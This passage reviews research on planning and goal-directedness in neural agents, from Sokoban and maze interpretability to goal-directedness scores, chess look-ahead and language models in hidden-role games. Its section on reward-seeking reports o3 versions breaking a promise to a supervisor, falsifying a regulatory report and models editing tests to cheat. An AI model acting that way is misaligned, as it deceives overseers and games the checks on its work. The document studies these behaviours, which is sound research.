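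They then searched a middle layer of the network, which has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of the channels, high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced their contents with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

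When Mini and colleagues set a single value in one of these channels to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best for places near the usual path to the top right-hand corner, and did not work at all for some places. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese's location.

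These interventions have a causal effect on the agent's behaviour, but that effect can be interpreted in more than one way. Mini and colleagues describe the interventions as giving the agent a new target. But the agent would behave the same way if its goal were still the cheese and the intervention had changed only its representation of the cheese's location. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing what the agent pursues without changing its information about the maze.

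### Attempts to find a goal and replace it

Some safety researchers hope to replace an advanced system's goal while leaving its ability to plan intact. This could work if the network has a general ability to plan and stores its goal separately. Early attempts with toy agents have had limited success.

One researcher trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The network had about 5 million parameters and trained for a billion steps. Probes could predict several candidate goals from its internal activity, but probes given only the visible game and the agent's inventory did equally well, because these usually make the sensible next task obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's activity, which had worked in Sokoban, did not make the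 agent pursue other goals.

Changing parameters worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted small sets of parameters from the copies into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters were enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. This might mean that some parameters encode how attractive an action is for a particular task. The researcher thought that the agent has separate reflexes for separate tasks, and that retraining strengthens one of them. The experiment gave no evidence of long-term planning or of one place that could hold any goal. The probes' failure is weaker evidence, since a goal could be stored in a form that simple probes can't read.

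Another researcher trained a much smaller network to pick up coloured keys on a 4 × 4 grid, and repeatedly switched the high reward between blue and purple keys. At first, the network needed more than one training phase to learn either task. Later, it could switch to the other colour within a single phase and usually reached an average reward of 0.9 to 0.95, out of a maximum of about 1. The same pattern appeared with all ten random seeds.

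The researcher took the fast relearning as a sign that the network might contain a separate goal component, and planned to look for it and edit it. One would also expect fast relearning from a network that keeps its navigation skill and readjusts a few connections between a colour and the response "approach". The network's input did not show which colour was currently rewarded, so it had to relearn after each switch, whereas a rat in a revaluation test changes its behaviour without relearning.

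### Foraging in a world the agent cannot see

In Sokoban and the cheese maze, the agent sees the whole board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld from Craftax. It is a harder world of 96 × 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. The agent has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. If it eats all the cows in an area, no more appear there for a while. It earns 0.5 per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that drops below half.

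The agents were model-free, and most had a recurrent network with 512 units. In a new world they first explored in widening loops around their starting point. Later they returned directly to food patches they could no longer see. They tended to choose patches where they had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. A network without recurrence did much worse, which suggests memory was important.

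Network size also affected performance in this world. A recurrent network with 64 units and about 550,000 parameters did much worse. Removing about 90 percent of the connections during training did not hurt the performance of the 512-unit network, but it did hurt that of a network with 128 units.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained a simple decoder to predict the agent's position from its internal state. The decoder did better than chance for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They interpret its success with future positions as a sign of implicit planning.

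That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. An agent's future position would also be predictable if its network encoded its current location and direction of travel and the agent habitually returned to the same places. The Sokoban work showed that decoding can reveal little about what a network uses, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not test whether altering the agent's internal state would change where it went. The map-like memory also did not come from reward alone. The researchers trained the agents to report their own position as well, and without this objective the decoder did no better than chance and performance fell in large worlds.

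ForageWorld would suit a revaluation test because the agent observes its own hunger and thirst. Experimenters could suddenly make the agent thirsty and see whether it turns towards a lake that is out of sight. But the agent has been thirsty many times in training, so it could pass this test with a stored response to thirst. A stronger test would make water harmful for the first time and give the agent some way to know this before it drinks.

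### How much the architecture contributed

The Sokoban network's design suits its task unusually well. Its memory is laid out like the board, each square exchanges information mainly with its neighbours, and several ticks of computation per move let a route grow before the agent acts. Training still had to produce the planning procedure, but this only required finding parameters that extend a route by one square and stop it at walls.

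Comparisons by Guez and colleagues suggest that this layout helps a great deal. A recurrent network with the same number of layers and ticks but no map-like memory solved 74 percent of new levels after a billion steps of training, compared with 99 percent for the map-like design. Two agents with built-in planning also solved fewer levels than the map-like design. One that simulated future moves with a model of the game solved 84 percent, and a network built to imitate a standard planning algorithm solved 56 percent. A large network with no recurrence solved 96 percent, so even in Sokoban a high score does not require this design.

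Researchers have found some evidence of planning in other designs. Bush and colleagues found signs of it in a network without recurrence, and preliminary signs in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan with causal influence in a Sokoban network without recurrence, and others have found look-ahead in a chess network. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

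Training the map-like design on Sokoban seems likely to produce planning. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random starting parameters. All four had developed channels for future moves and connections that extend routes, and most showed clear competition between routes. In the main network, the connections behind this competition formed after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Five networks of one design, trained on one game, are still a narrow basis for predicting what other training will produce.

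The evidence of planning is also strongest where the input is least like a continuous stream. A Sokoban level has a finite number of positions, the agent sees all of it, and each episode lasts at most 120 steps. Interventions there show that the agent acts on a plan. ForageWorld is closer to a continuous stream, since an agent may survive for thousands of steps and has to remember what it can't see, but the evidence of planning there comes only from behaviour and decoding.

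## Controlled tests of goal pursuit in language models

The Sokoban network has one goal, set by its game. A language model takes its task from a prompt, so an experimenter can give it a new goal in a sentence, with no further training. But when a model falls short of its goal, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability to reach it or had the ability and did not use it.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

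One way to measure goal-directedness is to ask how much a supposed goal helps to predict what an agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a score. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. The score compares it with a range of imaginary mice that all respond to the cheese but differ in how reliably they go for it. An imaginary mouse takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is the expected worth of the outcome and β sets the reliability. The score for a single choice is:

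score = max over β of E[ln π_β(a)] − ln(1/m)

Here π_β(a) is the probability that an imaginary mouse would take the real mouse's action, E is the average over the real mouse's actions, and m is the number of possible actions. If the real mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting imaginary mouse does too, and the average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing by coin flip would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

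The score measures the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policy's score fell because more policies could now reach the target by luck. The score also depends heavily on which goals the experimenter considers. Any model that always gives the same answer to a prompt fits the goal of writing that answer, so scoring a language model's own text would reveal very little. An agent that tries hard to reach a goal but makes many mistakes scores low, because its mistakes look like indifference to the goal.

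### Performance compared with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. Their measure is:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average performance on a task, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R* is the performance the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means the model performs no better than random, and a score of 1 means it fully uses its abilities.

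Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The possible towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm high, so random choices average 16 cm. Separate tests show that the model can measure blocks well enough to find the best pair 90 percent of the time, and that it otherwise picks the 16 cm pair. If it used this ability fully, its towers would average 17.8 cm. If they average 16.9 cm, it scores (16.9 − 16)/(17.8 − 16) = 0.5. Another model that measures so poorly that it could average at most 16.9 cm would score 1 with the same towers.

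In the real experiment, models learned the blocks' heights by taking measurements, without limit, that had random errors of about 10 percent. For blocks of 9 and 8 cm, measuring each once gives the wrong order about 20 percent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to under 1 percent.

To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task. In each simulation, they added errors of this size to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded that tower's true height.

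They used four tasks with three to five blocks:

- In the information task, the model built the tallest two-block tower.
- In the thinking task, it knew the heights and had to divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- In the execution task, it also had to build those towers, while 20 percent of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.
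- The combined task added the measuring.

Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the information and combined tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it continued without them and built a poor tower.

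Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the drop in performance. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length does not fully account for the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model stayed well below its estimated ability.

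The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues counted how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks with blocks. It is less clear that low scores reflect a lack of goal-directedness. Developers often train models to give short answers, so a model that stops measuring early may be trying to keep its answer short as well as build a tall tower, but the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A high score also doesn't rule out habit, since a model that always takes ten measurements, whatever they are for, would do well.

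### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one model more closely and also examined its internal representations. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model received a text map of a whole grid, wrote its reasoning, and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to full mazes. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times.

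The agent chose an optimal step 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. The experimenters then mirrored each grid, rotated it 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. An agent that had only learned to "go right", like the one in the corridor with the coin, would have failed badly on many of the altered grids.

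Further tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and nearly 99 percent of its steps were optimal. Fetching the key was a simple form of strategic behaviour, but the prompt explained what keys and doors did, and the model's training text surely included both.

With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Only about 3 percent of all its steps were non-optimal, and 75 percent of those went towards the key. Some of that 75 percent is probably coincidence, because on an open floor around half of the possible directions bring an agent closer to any given square. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the model took the one with a useless key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without a key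 (71 against 76 percent), but with at most 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be chance.

This is close to a revaluation test, since the key lost its value without any further training. The model passed in most runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it failed in the others because associations from training, where keys usually mean progress in a game, competed with the goal in the prompt.

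### What the model's activity contained

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activity just before and just after it wrote out its reasoning. Given the activity and a square's coordinates, a nonlinear probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Its accuracy was about 75 percent before the reasoning and 60 percent afterwards. The maps built from its predictions usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but showed walls poorly. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was 39 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for the nonlinear one.

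A different probe predicted the model's next ten steps. Its accuracy for the first step was 41.5 percent using activity from before the reasoning and 66.5 percent using activity from after it. For sequences of five or more steps, the probe was more accurate with the earlier activity, though accuracy was low. It got all of the first five steps right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the layout and the longer route towards representing the next step.

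However, a probe that had learned which routes are common would beat random guessing without reading a detailed plan, because routes often continue in a straight line. The Sokoban probes were tested against a harder baseline, probes that could see the board.

The blurred maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues found that 58 percent of the model's wrong steps on the true grid would have been right on the decoded map. A model that takes a sensible route through a grid it has misread is still pursuing its goal. But some wrong steps will be right on an inaccurate map by chance, and overall the model's steps fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded map.

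Replacing activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read it, did not change the model's choice of step. The choice changed only when activity was replaced in all layers at once, and only at the map itself or immediately before the answer. The evidence that this model acts on an internal map is therefore weaker than the evidence that the Sokoban network acts on its plan.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

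These tests ask whether a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked whether it pursues the approval of whatever scores its answers. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the user wants, so the experimenters made them conflict. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the method:

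1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

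The documents describe the preferences of graders and people, but never show a model acting on them. The experiment therefore resembles Adams and Dickinson's, in which rats learned separately about the lever and about the food. The model has to combine what it learned about the grader with what it had already learned about programming. Many of the preferences were arbitrary, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, so the model is unlikely to have stored a response to each one.

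Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose whatever it expects the testers to reward. The preferences also need to conflict, because in early trials models that learned only one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reward-training run that included no safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of tasks.

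On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but small or uncertain on some other tasks. On programming tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the preference for the grader over users probably fell.

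In a test of honesty, the model needed an editing tool to finish a task, but it could get the necessary permissions only by promising its supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
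|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The paper's main analysis of programming style compares such pairs by their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps changes near 0 or 100 percent from looking too small. On that scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the documents' main effect was to stop it from breaking the promise when they said the grader wanted honesty.

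### How far the o3 result goes

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already favoured the grader, and training to please users had been the least effective of the three.

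They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the method seems to detect something broader than this particular way of cheating.

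Later versions of o3 mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, so better memory of them might explain why the preference for the grader grew. This growth remained when Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, but the check is rather weak because it left at most 1.1 percent of the early version's answers on ten of the 14 sets of tasks. The preference for the grader also grew among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning does not explain the growth.

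The results are good evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader, and that this dependence grew during the run. They do not show how often reward training has this effect, because all four versions come from a single run and another run might have gone differently. The many thousands of answers reduce only the uncertainty about these four versions. The growth fits the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking, but testing that prediction would require a comparison with less varied training. The results also do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which had undergone safety training.

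The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters, because both would follow the grader in these tests.

### Is a goal only a description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can measure an objective property. In their example, a mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only secure it for later. Each description fits the mouse's behaviour, and an observer can always add further detail. On this view, a score shows how well a chosen description fits the agent, and another observer could choose a different one.

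Their objection also applies to the formal models behind the scores. If every move leads to the same result, random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour, and whether the agent counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer sets up the problem. The models are harder to apply when two mice compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects the first to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

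Rajcic and Søgaard do not think looking inside a network solves the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

That experiment is a weak argument against probes. It shows that simple classifiers could not compare the raw parameters of many separate networks. The Sokoban probes read the activity of a single network while it played, and changing that activity changed its moves. The point about descriptions is stronger, but many descriptions make different predictions. For example, an experimenter can feed the mouse something else first to see whether it wants cheese or only to stop being hungry. No experiment will settle every detail of a goal, but most purposes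 don't require that. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful where researchers state their assumptions, though they would rather study how agents behave in realistic simulations.

### What observation leaves open

There is also a mathematical limit on what behaviour can reveal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent chooses what its internal model of the world predicts will be best, and that these predictions are correct in the environment where people have observed it. The paper asks what the agent will do when the environment changes.

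In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. Patients who have good blood pressure and recover make up 20 percent of all patients with A and 40 percent with B. Another 20 percent have poor blood pressure and recover with either treatment. B is therefore better overall, since 60 percent of patients recover with it and 40 percent recover with A.

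Now every patient takes a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all of these figures. In one, 80 percent of the new patients would recover with B and 20 percent with A, while in the other, 80 percent would recover with A and 40 percent with B. The models differ about patients who used to have poor blood pressure, and nobody has seen how those patients respond once it improves. An observer who knows the AI's exact goal therefore still cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

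Sometimes an observer can rule out a choice. In this simple case, the AI will certainly reject A if

P(good blood pressure and recovery with B) > P(good blood pressure and recovery with A) + P(poor blood pressure).

In the example this would require 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. The inequality would hold if 90 percent of patients had good blood pressure to begin with and the two recovery figures were 0.8 and 0.3, since 0.8 > 0.3 + 0.1. The less the new conditions differ from what the observer has seen, the more the observer can learn from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that no choice can be ruled out if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how.

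Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder still. The AI might be pursuing something other than recovery that tends to accompany it, and if we know nothing about how closely the two are related, its past behaviour does not narrow down what it will choose. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices reveal its model of the world, but their proof assumes that the experimenter can set the agent a wide range of goals. Observing the AI in more environments also narrows the possibilities.

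### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

Internal evidence could help when behavioural evidence is not enough. In the medical example, a probe that read the AI's prediction of how many new patients would recover with each treatment would distinguish the two models before anyone used the second drug. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's internal algorithm could reveal which outcomes it pursues, including ones that an observer had not thought to test. Researchers would still have to check such evidence against behaviour, as they did with the Sokoban network.

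Arghal and colleagues argue for this combination, though their own experiment shows only a correlation between the internal map and the model's actions. Højmark and colleagues cite some causal evidence about graders from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from harder ones, and this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers intervened against the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was helping it to score well.

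## Strategic behaviour against opponents and in deployed agents

Unlike the walls of a maze, an opponent responds to what the agent does, so a move that looks good can turn out badly after the reply. In chess, a knight is worth about three pawns. If a knight takes a pawn and another pawn recaptures, the knight's side gains 1 and loses 3, for a net result of −2. A policy that accounts for the reply can avoid this exchange, which it would choose if it were based only on the immediate gain.

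### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. A fixed opponent may keep falling for the same trick, so a network trained against it gains little by learning anything else. A copy eventually learns to counter the trick, which then stops earning reward. Self-play therefore rewards foresight, because opponents learn to exploit short-sighted moves. But a stored rule such as "don't take guarded pawns with a knight" can earn the same reward, so strong play does not prove that a network is planning.

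The best-known self-play programs also relied on more than a reward-trained network. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo, which beat human champions at Go, combined reward training with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples such as expert games. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. All three combined their networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate procedure that tries out sequences of moves before each turn. Their victories therefore don't show whether the networks would plan without the search.

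### A bluff without any idea of deceit

A small card game shows how reward can produce misleading behaviour. Players A and B each put one chip in the pot. A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and B doesn't see it. A can fold and lose the chip, or bet one more. If A bets, B can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding one. After a call, A wins two chips with a high card and loses two with a low card.

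A should always bet with a high card. The table gives A's average winnings per game for three ways of playing a low card.

| How often A bets with a low card | B always folds when A bets | B always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.50 |
| One time in three | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0 |

A wins nothing on average if it never bluffs, because B learns to fold, or if it always bluffs, because B learns to call. If A bluffs with one in three of its low cards, a quarter of its bets are bluffs. When A bets, B then loses one chip on average whether it calls (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2) or folds, so A wins an average of a third of a chip per game whatever B does.

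Reward training can teach a policy to bluff even if the policy has no concept of bluffing. With a low card, folding always earns −1. If B calls half the time, betting earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so the update makes betting more likely. The resulting policy needs only two numbers, the probability of betting with each card, and its bets mislead B even though it contains nothing about B's beliefs.

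A revaluation test would distinguish this policy from a player who bluffs to make B fold. Suppose both receive reliable notice that B will call every bet from now on, so bluffing loses two chips and folding loses only one. A player who considers B's response would stop bluffing immediately, while the two stored numbers would still produce a bluff one time in three. The stored policy is hard to beat because training adjusted it for opponents' responses, but it does not adjust for them during a game.

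*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of unexpected AI behaviour, describes how the poker program Libratus outplayed champions in 2017 with misleading, aggressive "overbets" that were not then part of top-level play. Libratus calculated its strategy without a neural network. The survey cites this and similar cases to argue that reward-driven algorithms can find strategies with no human precedent.

### Stratego, Generals.io and hide-and-seek

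Self-play does not always settle on a good policy. In the card game, if A bluffs too much, B learns to call. A then learns to stop bluffing, B learns to fold, and bluffing works again. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a learning algorithm intended to settle near an equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing policy alone. Stratego players arrange their pieces at the start and hide the pieces' ranks from each other. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepNash learned both the arrangement and the play from scratch and reached the level of human experts. It used no search and no explicit model of its opponent, so its strategy had to come from reward training and be stored in the network.

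A later program, Ataraxos, beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) attributes the win to self-play combined with search during the game. Ataraxos plays better than DeepNash, but its win is weaker evidence about what a network can do alone because it also relied on search.

The real-time strategy game Generals.io, in which players have incomplete information, is closer to continuous input. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer by plain policy-gradient self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on a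 public ladder. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters, perhaps partly because averaging smooths out cycles like the one in the card game.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with standard reinforcement learning. Six phases of strategy emerged, each putting new pressure on the other team. For example, hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. The agents received no direct reward for building or climbing, but learned both because they helped with hiding and seeking.

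This is good evidence that competitive training can produce long sequences of useful actions. It is less clear that a seeker is strategic once its training stops, because the counter to the shelters emerged over further training, and a seeker might have failed against an unfamiliar kind of shelter. A stronger test would give trained agents a new tool and count how many use it sensibly in their first game.

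### Language models in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes, so success depends on what other players believe. A language model starts with an advantage over the hide-and-seek agents because its training text contains a lot of human argument, persuasion and lying.

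He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, separated some of the effects of imitation and reward training. They first trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, to imitate winning players' turns from 292 games played by three stronger models. During the reward training that followed, the model controlled one player while Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, played the opposing team. The reward depended mainly on whether the model won or lost, with a penalty for outputs that the game could not parse. Each version of the model then controlled a whole team against Gemma in the three training games and three others.

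| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in training games | Wins in other games |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Original model with a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After imitation and reward training | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation helped only in games the model had practised, while reward training also helped in new ones. This transfer was unreliable, however. In a second run with the same method, success in new games rose to 51.4 percent and then fell back to 38.1 percent, while success in the training games still reached 81.4 percent. With longer training, the model's messages often became formulaic and its habits rigid.

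After reward training, the model won more often as the majority team, which has to find the hidden players, against both Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B. Its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against in training, rose from 40.8 to 57.2 percent. When it played the hidden team, its success against Gemma rose from 51.9 to 74.4 percent, but its success against Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 37.5 percent. The model may have learned how to mislead Gemma specifically rather than opponents in general.

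Model size made more difference in new games than in the training games. With the same training, a version with 1.7 billion parameters won 80.8 percent of the training games and one with 32 billion won 82.2 percent. In the new games, the smaller model won 36.7 percent and the larger one 55.6 percent. This fits the idea that a small network can learn a few games well through narrow rules, though the larger models were also better at the new games before any training.

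In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) got worse results when they rewarded only wins. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden team tries to sabotage missions, it rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39. One explanation is that a single score at the end of a long game gives little information about which of many statements and votes helped.

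More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for identifying each player's team from a partial record of an Avalon game, its accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. In a related test, its guesses improved most late in the game, when it had more votes and mission results to use. But the experimenters had supplied part of the strategy by deciding that the model should learn to infer hidden teams.

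Two features of He and colleagues' training may explain why rewarding wins was enough for their model. The model had already imitated strong players, so it started with useful moves to reinforce. They also played each starting position eight times and compared the results, which stops an easy position from making every move in it look good. Neither group tested these explanations directly.

Results in negotiation are similar. He et al. describe work by Hua et al. (2026), who trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on six two-party tasks, including bargaining over prices and scheduling meetings. Training on one task helped most with other tasks that had a similar structure. An earlier system, Cicero, played the negotiation game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a separate strategic planner, so the language model did not have to learn to plan.

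### A chess network that represents its own future moves

A network's wins do not show how it chooses its moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. They removed the search and studied the part of the network that chooses moves, a transformer with 109 million parameters. Without search, this transformer reaches a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

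The network learns from search as well as reward. The engine plays against itself using search, and the network learns to predict which moves the search examined most often. Reward enters mainly through a second output, which learns to predict who will win and guides the search. Any look-ahead in the network may therefore be a compressed copy of the search its designers provided.

Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity before the first move should contain information about the rook's later move to h4. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, so the experimenters could test this as follows:

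1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affects the network's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run the network on both the original and the changed position.
3. Run it on the original again, but replace its activity at one square, in one layer, with the activity from the changed position.
4. Measure how much less likely the network becomes to choose the correct first move.

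Replacing the network's layer 10 activity at the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

The experimenters also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the number for that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy. These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about its own future moves. But the puzzles were chosen because they seemed to require look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead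 in ordinary games.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. Its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

Look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose another. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose.

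Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead was working much as usual. They suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding it. When they changed the network's activity to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. No layer had previously solved some of the 519, so the change did more than uncover existing solutions.

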